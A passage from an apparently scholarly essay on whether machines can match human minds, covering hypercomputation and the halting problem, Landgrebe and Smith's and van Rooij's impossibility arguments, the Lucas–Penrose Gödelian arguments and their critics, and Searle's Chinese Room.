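Daniel Dennett argued more carefully from the Church-Turing thesis to computer models of the mind. He held that a psychological theory must explain intelligence without assuming a smaller intelligent agent inside the head. It has to divide the mind into parts, and those parts into simpler ones, until it reaches tasks that any fool could do by rote. A Turing machine can do any such task, so a computer should be able to run a complete psychological theory. Piccinini accepted this for theories that describe the mind as following procedures, but objected that the simplest parts of a mechanism may be unintelligent without following any procedure. Stomachs digest food without performing computations, and neurons might produce thought without performing them either.

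### A machine for the halting problem

Copeland's distinction would matter little if every possible machine were in fact equivalent to some Turing machine. He and Proudfoot used the name "hypercomputer" for a machine that would compute what no Turing machine can. The standard example of such a task is the halting problem: to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because one that has run for a million years might still stop tomorrow. The proof that no program can solve the problem is short:

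1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer when it receives the text of a program and an input.
2. A programmer could use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
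4. So there is no such program as H.

It is nevertheless easy to describe a computer that would solve the problem. Its first step takes half a second, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, it completes infinitely many steps in one second. It runs the program in question and switches on a lamp if the program stops. After one second, the lamp is on if the program stops and off if it never does. The proof does not rule out this machine, because it applies only when H is an ordinary program.

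Such a machine may be physically impossible. The 144th step would have to take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, and nobody has a tested theory of what happens on that scale. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, a reply to Copeland, concludes that machines which complete infinitely many steps are impossible in the actual world. Other designs rely on exotic spacetimes in which a computer could run forever while an observer waits only a finite time for the result. According to Copeland's encyclopedia entry, some machines can certainly do more than Turing machines if "machine" includes anything one can consistently describe. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether any machine that obeys the actual laws of physics can.

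In *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, Copeland also drew on Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis, which introduced what Turing called a new kind of machine, the O-machine. Copeland used it to argue against several fashionable positions in the philosophy of mind. An O-machine is an ordinary Turing machine that can consult an "oracle", which answers questions such as whether a given program halts. Turing declined to describe the oracle, except to say that it could not be a machine. The O-machine is therefore useful mathematics, but Turing gave no hint of how to build one.

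The logician Martin Davis thought it was a mistake to study hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what Turing machines can do. Davis (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, was replying to designs such as neural networks whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. In theory, such networks can compute things that Turing machines cannot. Davis objected that they do so only if someone first supplies an uncomputable connection strength, so the uncomputable output depends on an uncomputable input. No measurement could confirm that a component had such a value, because a measurement gives only finitely many digits and some computable number has the same ones. Davis argued against hypercomputation again in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*.

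*Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes Davis as finding any more general form of computation "extremely doubtful" given the success of ordinary computers, and replies that this view has become hard to maintain. It cites the logician Philip Welch's remark that proofs against hypercomputation may be like proofs that fairies are logically impossible, which are hard to make convincing. Davis hardly needed such a proof, because he argued that nobody had described a hypercomputer that anyone could build, which could be true even if the idea is logically consistent.

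### Are people hypercomputers?

Copeland left it open whether the brain is a hypercomputer. In *Superminds* (2003), Bringsjord and Zenzen claimed that human minds process information in ways that no Turing machine can, and that they also have properties that no machine of any kind can have. They stated in their "Supermind Manifesto" that they aimed to overthrow computationalism. One of their arguments was that mathematicians can reason about infinitely long formulas and proofs, while a Turing machine handles only finite strings. But mathematicians write their reasoning about infinite objects in finitely many symbols, and a computer can work with those symbols too. Bringsjord and Zenzen need evidence that mathematicians do more than work with such symbols.

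People do not seem able to solve the halting problem in general. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false. The program is a few lines long, but no mathematician can tell by looking at it whether it will stop. When people settle such questions, they do so by finding a proof or a counterexample, and a computer can search for either. This removes the most obvious evidence that human minds are more powerful than Turing machines, though it does not prove that they aren't.

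Davis thought there was every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He considered it unknown whether they do anything else, but thought that Ockham's razor, the preference for the simpler hypothesis, favoured the view that they do not. Piccinini also found little if any evidence that people could build and use a hypercomputer, and he saw no reason to expect that a small, warm object like a brain has access to exotic spacetimes. But he did not conclude that the brain is an ordinary computer, because he thought it might not compute at all and that only research on neurons could settle the question. The computer scientist William Rapaport, preparing for a debate with Bringsjord, noted in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that no argument that some part of cognition is uncomputable has been as widely accepted as the proof about the halting problem.

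### From logic to physics

If the Church–Turing thesis doesn't show that a digital computer can do whatever a brain does, a claim about physics might. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. People now often call this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, though neither Church nor Turing held it. Deutsch found that a classical Turing machine could not perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could. A classical computer can still calculate the probabilities of a quantum computer's results to any accuracy, though it may need far more time, so a quantum computer is not a hypercomputer.

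Piccinini also separated a "modest" physical thesis, about systems that compute, from a "bold" one about every physical system, including the weather and the solar system. Writers often treat the two as one claim.

| Claim | What it would allow | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | A Turing machine calculates whatever a clerk can by rote | Logicians generally accept it |
| Modest physical thesis | A Turing machine computes whatever any physically possible computing machine can | Open, with little evidence of exceptions |
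| Bold physical thesis | A Turing machine computes whatever any physical system does | False if nature contains real randomness, and hard to state exactly for continuous quantities |
| Deutsch's principle | A universal quantum computer perfectly simulates any finite physical system | A conjecture about physics |

The modest thesis cannot be applied to the brain until someone shows that the brain computes. The bold thesis applies to the brain, but Piccinini thought it would support computationalism only trivially. It would make the brain a computer only in the sense in which everything is one, so it could not explain how brains differ from stomachs.

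That matters less for the possibility of strong AI. To find out whether a computer could match human behaviour, we don't need a theory of what thinking is, and we may not need a perfect simulation either. Piccinini listed the obstacles to even an approximate simulation. If a system behaves randomly, a computer can calculate only the courses it might take. If a system is chaotic, tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so the simulation will soon diverge from the original. And if any physical process is uncomputable, then in a strict sense no present method can approximate it.

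Randomness and chaos would prevent a computer from predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but not from being as intelligent as that person. A simulated storm can drift away from the real one after a week and still behave like a storm. Likewise, if chance made a few of someone's neurons fire differently this morning, the person might choose different words at lunch but could hold a conversation just as well. An emulation could get its random events from a physical source of noise, or from a program whose output no test of practical length can distinguish from noise.

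An uncomputable process in the brain would be a more serious problem if thinking depended on it. Even then, any finite record of behaviour would be computable, because an ordinary program can store the answers to any finite list of questions. A human life contains finitely many conversations, so some program would give all the same replies, as Dainton's library of stored conversations illustrates. But the library would be too large to exist. If each character of English carries about one bit of information, there are around 10<sup>300</sup> sensible texts of a thousand characters, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Supporters of claim 2 need a program small enough to exist and a way for someone to find it, and recent critics have concentrated on these two requirements.

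### Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is mathematically impossible. By AGI they mean a machine that matches the general intelligence of human beings. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay dated October 9, answer the objection that brains must be computable because they are physical. They are strict materialists, so an appeal to the brain's physical nature does not trouble them. Their own argument can be put in four lines:

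1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, one that evolves, depends on its context and constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour of human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support line 3 with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £90. Over time nearly every player loses about 5 per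 cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is also non-ergodic, but much less regular than this gamble. A program that learns from past examples relies on the assumption that future cases will come from the same distribution, and they hold that this assumption always fails in human affairs.

They apply the same objection to the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find that network. It also applies only to a fixed function, and they doubt that human behaviour is one.

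Their opponents argue from physics that the brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to physical law, so by Deutsch's principle a quantum computer could simulate it as accurately as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith claim that this "establishes nothing" against their thesis, for three reasons. First, Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. Second, using it would require knowing the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the environment that the brain exchanges energy with. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not make an open environment predictable.

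They are right that the principle is unproven and does not provide a model. But they also write that they are not claiming a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable once the model was known, which concedes much of what a defender of possibility in principle wants. The remaining obstacle is ignorance of the model, and that is an obstacle in principle only if a law of nature makes it permanent. Quantum mechanics has such a law, which forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state, but it would rule out an emulation only if intelligence depended on the exact state of every particle. That is unlikely, because people remain intelligent while their brains replace molecules, lose cells and warm up with a fever. As for the open environment, living brains cannot predict it either.

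Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already found a similar gap in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He distinguished an epistemic "cannot", meaning that mathematicians know of no method for modelling complex systems fully, from a logical "cannot", meaning that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical claim and compare it to the proof about the halting problem, but according to Rapaport they offer no such proof, only evidence for the epistemic claim. They dismiss the prospect of new mathematics partly by citing the pessimism of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answered that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined the calculus. He also noted that the book relies on a complex-systems textbook that describes such systems as algorithmic.

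He also questioned whether AGI requires a perfect model of the brain. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car doesn't need a mathematical guarantee of safety to drive as well as they do. People can converse even though they understand one another imperfectly. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within that range, by whatever method works. Simulating a person's abilities may be enough, without emulating the brain behind them. Rapaport thought that partial models might even be necessary, because an agent that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

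One of Rapaport's replies misreads Landgrebe and Smith. They say that approximations of a complex system deviate exponentially from reality, and he took this to suggest that complete modelling belongs to NP, a class of problems in complexity theory. But errors that grow over time are different from calculations that take too long. His point about perfection is the better answer, since a model may diverge from the person it copies and still be intelligent.

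Rapaport's reply shows that the book has not proved impossibility, but it leaves open whether an adequate partial model exists. Landgrebe and Smith can point out that a model good enough for syntax may not be good enough for a lifetime of unfamiliar situations. How far partial models can go is a question for experiment, so the essay next disputes the benchmark results their opponents cite.

### Is learning from people too hard?

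The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors attempted the kind of proof Rapaport had asked for. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, so that no computer can solve large cases in practice. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions and must build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour.

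Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, whose behaviour is appropriate at least slightly more often than a random choice would be:

probability of appropriate behaviour ≥ (number of appropriate behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + *ε*

Here *ε* is a small margin that may shrink as situations get larger, but not too quickly. The task looks undemanding, which is why a proof that it is intractable would be striking. The proof compares it with a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance:

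1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to determine which.
2. Suppose that some method could quickly learn human-like behaviour from examples.
3. Give that method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it finds a program that beats guessing, a short program for the answers exists. If it fails, there is none.
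4. The method would then quickly solve an intractable problem. So there is no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error in the third step. The imagined method can learn from examples of what people do, but the proof assumes that it can also learn from examples from an arbitrary source, provided a computer can generate them efficiently. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people see have a characteristic structure. The proof shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

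To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet programs learned to do it years ago. By the same reasoning, even learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than a medium grey would be intractable.

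He saw no easy way to repair the proof. A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and nobody has one. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a structure well suited to natural images, and some other structure might suit human behaviour equally well. It would not be enough for a defender to find a part of human behaviour that no method can learn, such as the output of someone who enciphers messages with a secret key. Other people can't predict that output either, so failing to predict it would not make a machine less intelligent than a person.

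Guerzhoy acknowledged that he had not proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, so the question remains open. Even if someone repaired the proof, it would support a narrower claim than the one van Rooij and her colleagues make. It would show that learning from records of human behaviour takes impractically long as the situations grow larger. It would not apply to an engineer who copied a brain, because the engineer would not be learning from such records.

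## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds are not machines?

The best-known attempt to prove that no computer could match a human mind is much older than those of Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and her colleagues. It starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. Penrose gave the argument a new form in 1994. Logicians commonly regard both versions as inconclusive. The gap in Lucas's argument is fairly easy to find, but Penrose's second argument is much harder to fault.

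### What Gödel proved

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, all definite enough that a computer could check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of its axioms is that 0 does not come after any other number. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove false statements, as long as it does not also prove their negations.

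Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turned claims about what a system can prove into claims about numbers. For any system F that can do simple arithmetic, he could then write an arithmetical statement that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". This is the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F) for short. It is true if F is consistent:

1. Suppose that F proves G(F).
2. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and F can reproduce any such calculation. So F also proves that F proves G(F).
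3. But G(F) amounts to the claim that F does not prove G(F). So F proves both G(F) and its negation, and F is inconsistent.
4. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F). In that case G(F) is true.

If F is sound, it cannot prove the negation of G(F) either, because the negation is false. F therefore leaves at least one question of arithmetic undecided. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The logician Barkley Rosser later found a different statement that F leaves undecided as long as F is consistent. A mathematician could add G(F) to the axioms, but the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence of its own.

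F can also reproduce the reasoning in lines 1 to 4, so it proves "If F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could prove its own consistency as well, it would prove G(F), which line 4 rules out. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem, and most of the problems with Lucas's argument come from it.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas argued roughly as follows:

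1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. A machine that models the mind has to be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. So it has a Gödel sentence, which it cannot produce as true.
4. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
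6. The same is true of any other machine.

Lucas answered several simple objections. An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, or even a routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences for ever, but the improved machine would correspond to another formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had remarked that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied by comparing the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first and has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can do. Lucas then needs to find only something that this particular machine cannot do. He also argued that Gödel's method would still apply to machines that make some choices at random, because to remain consistent they could choose only among valid steps.

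The weak point is line 4. When Lucas first tried the argument on the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, Putnam objected that a person can know that the Gödel sentence is true only if they know that the system is consistent. Gödel's proof establishes only the conditional "If F is consistent, then G(F) is true", which the machine can prove too. To do better than the machine, the person has to find out whether F is consistent.

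Seeing whether a system is consistent can be very hard. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show this, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation and so contradict the extra axiom. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and no contradiction can follow from them. So anyone who could see whether this system is consistent would have settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that carries a million-dollar prize.

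Lucas's supporters might answer that an idealised mathematician, with unlimited time and patience, could settle the matter. But a mathematician who could recognise every consistent system as consistent could also solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Koellner points out that nobody can start the argument by assuming this ability, because that would assume the conclusion. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, finds it implausible that even an idealised mind has this ability, and refers to similar remarks by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf in 1967 and the logician Per Lindström in 2001.

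Putnam had also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas's argument would not apply to it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes rather than "set policies". When people notice that they have contradicted themselves, they withdraw one of the statements, whereas an inconsistent machine would output any statement. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof inside the system.

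Even if Lucas is right that people are consistent, it doesn't follow that the machine proposed as a model of the mind is consistent. Lucas admitted this when he wrote, "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." Even that claim assumes that the machine matches the human mind, which Lucas denied. But he could assume his opponent's thesis in order to refute it, and Penrose later based his best argument on a similar assumption.

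### Suppose that I am F

Penrose first made his argument from Gödel's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to find mathematical truth. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) accepted this conclusion but did not think it threatened AI. If people's reasoning corresponds to some sound system F, then by Gödel's theorem they cannot prove that F is sound. F might be a simulation of the whole brain, and nobody should expect to verify its soundness by inspecting it.

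Penrose had argued that people could inspect F because they could check its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that a neural network does not come as a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent list, but its rules may be as complicated as the network itself.

Penrose (1996) answered that he had meant only to show that a sound algorithm nobody could recognise as sound was far-fetched. Such an algorithm would have to answer subtle questions of set theory correctly, which made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thought natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational capacity to understand. But computers can play chess, which our ancestors had no use for either, so his opponents can agree that the capacity is general and still think it is computational.

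The second argument comes later in *Shadows of the Mind*. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book, including one by Moravec, and Penrose complained that only Chalmers had discussed the argument he considered central. In it, "I am F" is short for the claim that F proves exactly those mathematical statements that people could in principle prove. The "I" is an idealised mathematician, so ordinary slips do not count. Spelled out, the argument is this:

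1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound. So F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. By line 1 the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. In lines 1 to 4 I have proved that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. This conditional holds whether or not I am F.
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove. So F proves "If I am F, then G(F′) is true".
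7. F′ includes F and also has the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts line 4.
8. So I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

I trust my own methods, so under the supposition in line 1 I also trust F. The argument therefore does not require anyone to examine F and see that it is sound, and Putnam's objection to Lucas does not apply to it.

Chalmers wrote that the argument seemed to reach its conclusion "as if by magic", but he found none of the obvious flaws of its predecessors. In his version, he supposed "I know that I am F", which leads only to the conclusion that nobody could know which formal system they are. He thought even this would threaten AI, because scientists could then never discover that the brain works by some particular program. Penrose insisted that he needed only the weaker supposition "I am F", and that his conclusion was therefore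 stronger.

### The trouble with trusting oneself

Line 2 depends on my being certain that my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another of the nine commentators, Chalmers showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without F.

He imagined a thinker who knows basic arithmetic, draws the logical consequences of what they are certain of, and knows what they are certain of. The thinker is also certain that their certainties never contradict one another. With Gödel's technique the thinker can construct a statement S that amounts to "I am not certain of S", and then reason as follows:

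1. Suppose that I were certain of S. Then I would be certain that I am certain of S. But I would also be certain of what follows from S, namely that I am not certain of S. So my certainties would contradict one another.
2. I am certain that they do not. So I am not certain of S.
3. But that is exactly what S amounts to. So I have just proved S, and I am now certain of it.
4. By line 1, my certainties contradict one another.

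The contradiction does not depend on the thinker being a computer, since an immaterial soul that met the same conditions would also reach it. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. In his view, the contradiction is a reason to give up certainty of one's own soundness, and "I am F" may still be true. Perhaps people are sound but cannot be unassailably certain that they are. A mathematician who is only very confident in her methods avoids the contradiction, but then she has not strictly proved the conditional in line 5 of Penrose's argument, and F need not prove it either.

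Penrose replied that such contradictions arise only if there is no restriction on what the thinker's certainties can be about. He restricted his own argument to P-sentences, his term for claims that a particular computation never halts. Goldbach's conjecture is a P-sentence, but S is not, because S is about what the thinker is certain of. Penrose imagined a being that makes pronouncements only on P-sentences and is always right. The being can privately recognise that it is always right without contradiction, because this recognition is not one of its pronouncements.

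This example shows that trusting oneself need not lead to contradiction. But the restriction undermines lines 3 and 6 of Penrose's own argument. In line 6, F has to prove "If I am F, then G(F′) is true". That conditional is not a P-sentence, because "I am F" is a claim about everything people can prove, so a system that handles only P-sentences would not contain it. Line 3 fails because F′ proves every statement that F proves to follow from "I am F", and F could be right about P-sentences but wrong about such conditionals. Stern objects to the same two steps, and shows that the problem remains even if the restriction is relaxed to allow all statements of ordinary arithmetic.

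The philosopher Stewart Shapiro had reached a similar verdict in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), where he challenged opponents of mechanism to find a sound argument that does not rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability. An unrestricted notion of truth applies even to statements about truth. This allows paradoxes such as "This statement is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Shapiro held that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if truth and knowability are unrestricted. The usual restrictions either break the argument or add assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

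Stern traces the inconsistency to results that the logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague published in the early 1960s. Penrose needs the principles that whatever people can prove is true, and that once they have proved something, they can prove that it is provable. These principles lead to a contradiction when applied to the statement "People cannot prove this statement". If people could prove it, it would be true, and so they could not prove it. They therefore cannot prove it, but this reasoning is itself a proof of it. Stern did construct a theory of truth in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument, but he found the argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

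Some of Penrose's critics would have welcomed his conclusion. By 2003 Selmer Bringsjord, who argued in *Superminds* that people are hypercomputers, had published sixteen formal arguments against strong AI. Yet in *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Bringsjord and Hong Xiao found many technical errors in the case Penrose made in *Shadows of the Mind*. They argued that, at best, it commits one of three fallacies: denying the antecedent (inferring "not q" from "if p then q" and "not p"), begging the question, or using a term in two senses. They dismissed Penrose's 1996 version as the "same confused refrain" that Lucas had begun. This is unfair to Penrose's second argument, which avoids the premise that defeated Lucas. But their rejection of it carries some weight, because they cannot have been defending computationalism.

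### What people can know about their own program

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. He held that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that people could never prove, or both. His reasoning, as Koellner sets it out, needs only the first incompleteness theorem. If some machine proves exactly what people could in principle prove, and people prove only truths, then the machine is sound. There is then an arithmetical truth that the machine cannot prove, so people cannot prove it either.

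Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the first half was true and the second false, but did not claim to have proved either. He hoped that solving the paradoxes about notions such as truth would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

A mechanist therefore has to accept that humans may never be able to know some truths about numbers. Penrose recalled that this possibility disturbed him as a student, when he held a view close to strong AI. He gave up that view after a course on logic at Cambridge in 1952–53 persuaded him that Gödel's theorem implied no such limit on human reason. The theorem alone neither implies the limit nor rules it out. Many questions about numbers remain unanswered, and it would not be very surprising if some stayed that way.

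Koellner tested how far proof can settle the disagreement. He used EAT, a formal theory that extends arithmetic with axioms about truth and about what an idealised human mind can prove. This mind knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It never proves a falsehood, and when it can prove something, it can also prove that it can. Koellner chose axioms this generous because if even such a powerful mind might be a machine, Lucas's argument clearly fails.

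The table gives the main results, which the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had proved. A machine "matches" the idealised mind if it proves exactly the same mathematical statements.

| Claim | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine matches the mind | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can know that some Turing machine matches it | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the mind can know to match it | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

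To see why the last claim fails, suppose the mind knew that a certain machine matched it. Since the mind knows that it proves only truths, it would know that the machine was sound and therefore consistent. The mind could then prove the machine's Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove, so the machine would not match the mind.

This argument does not apply to the second claim. A detective can know that one of the guests is the thief without knowing which one. Likewise, an idealised mind could know that it was equivalent to some Turing machine without knowing which machine. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism overlooked this distinction. They may have seen that nobody could prove which machine they are, and concluded that they are not a machine.

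These results show only that the axioms leave open the possibility that people are machines, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a further assumption. They also concern only what an idealised mind can prove, not how it proves it. Stern notes that mechanism can mean something stronger, that the mind works in the way some particular algorithm does, and refers readers to Lindström and Shapiro on the difference.

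EAT cannot express Penrose's second argument. Its grammar does not allow a statement to be about whether people can prove that same statement, which avoids the paradox described by Myhill and Montague. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore built a richer system, DTK, in which statements can be about their own truth and provability. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. The last result still holds if the axioms about human provability are strengthened. Koellner also gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

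So Gödel's hope remains unfulfilled. A logician might still find a compelling new principle that settles the question, but Lucas and Penrose did not supply one. In his course *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, the philosopher Wesley Wrigley of the London School of Economics reaches the same verdict on Penrose, arguing that the incompleteness theorems do not show that the mind is non-computational.

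### If Penrose were right

If the second argument worked, no digital computer could prove everything that an idealised human mathematician can. Like Searle, Penrose held that suitable physical activity in the brain produces awareness, but unlike Searle, he concluded that no computer can properly simulate this activity. If Penrose was right, claim 2 would be false, and a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would leave out something that people need in order to think.

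The step from ideal mathematicians to actual brains is also open to doubt. Actual mathematicians write only finitely many proofs in their lifetimes, and some of those are wrong. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, mentioned Alfred Kempe's mistaken nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose replied that such errors are correctable, and that Kempe's attempt had contributed an important idea to the successful proof of 1976. He asked how people could recognise and approach a standard of proof beyond computation if they were only computers.

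But computers can approach such a standard too. No program can identify every computation that runs for ever, but a program that searches for proofs can identify more and more of them the longer it runs. A mathematical community might likewise get closer to the ideal each century without being able to reach it. Penrose conceded that this was not unreasonable at first sight, but he thought it did not explain how mathematicians grasp the ideas behind a proof, which matter to them far more than the symbols.

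His argument would not refute claim 1 in any case, because engineers could use the same physics, as Chalmers later replied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that strong AI, in the sense of a machine with human cognitive abilities, is false if Lucas is correct. That holds only if "machine" means a Turing machine. Lucas allowed that people might one day build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own and could answer its Gödel question. He would have said that it was no longer "a machine, within the meaning of the act", because nobody could work out what it would do from its parts. A defender of claim 1 can accept this narrower use of "machine".

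Even the new physics would have to be unusual. Penrose noted that Gödel's method applies to more than computers. The method also reveals limits in a Turing machine with an oracle for the halting problem, and Penrose meant his conclusion to cover any definite system of this sort that people could know about. So if his argument worked, finding a hypercomputer in the brain would be enough only if no such system could capture its powers.

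Penrose looked for the missing process where quantum mechanics meets gravity, and suggested that it takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. McDermott noted that the proposal requires large-scale quantum effects in the brain. Feferman (1995) observed in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that it also requires a non-computational change to quantum physics that nobody had yet found. Chalmers thought that readers who rejected the argument from Gödel had little reason to accept the physics, though Penrose said he had other strong motives for it.

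Chalmers also doubted that the proposal would help explain consciousness. Penrose found it hard to see how carrying out a computation could give rise to an inner life, and Chalmers found it just as hard to see how a quantum process in a microtubule could.

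## Is running a program enough for understanding?

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that a human mathematician can do and a computer cannot. Searle's argument does not depend on such a difference. In his 1999 review of Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and held that this would be irrelevant to whether they understood anything. He was disputing claim 4, that a computer could have a mind merely by running a program.

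### The Chinese room and the Chess Room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, which he can tell apart only by their shapes, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass other symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions, the rule book is a computer program, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that if running the program gives him no understanding, it cannot by itself give a computer any, because a computer has nothing relevant that he lacks.

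According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's first version, from 1980, has him receive three batches of Chinese writing, and the people outside the room call the first batch "a script". The word came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories, such as a visit to a restaurant. Searle was replying to the claim that these programs literally understood the stories, but he meant his conclusion to cover every possible program.

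In the review, Searle adapted the story to Deep Blue. Kurzweil had suggested that the machine "was indeed thinking through the implications of each move and countermove". According to Searle, it instead examined 200 million positions a second and, by press accounts, could look twelve levels ahead. It scored each final position using some 8,000 factors, such as the mobility of the pieces, then worked back to find the move that led to the best score. He argued that the symbols for the pieces meant nothing to the machine and could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. In his "Chess Room", a man who has never heard of chess looks up symbols in a book, passes other symbols back and wins his games. People outside take him for a good player, but he understands nothing of chess.

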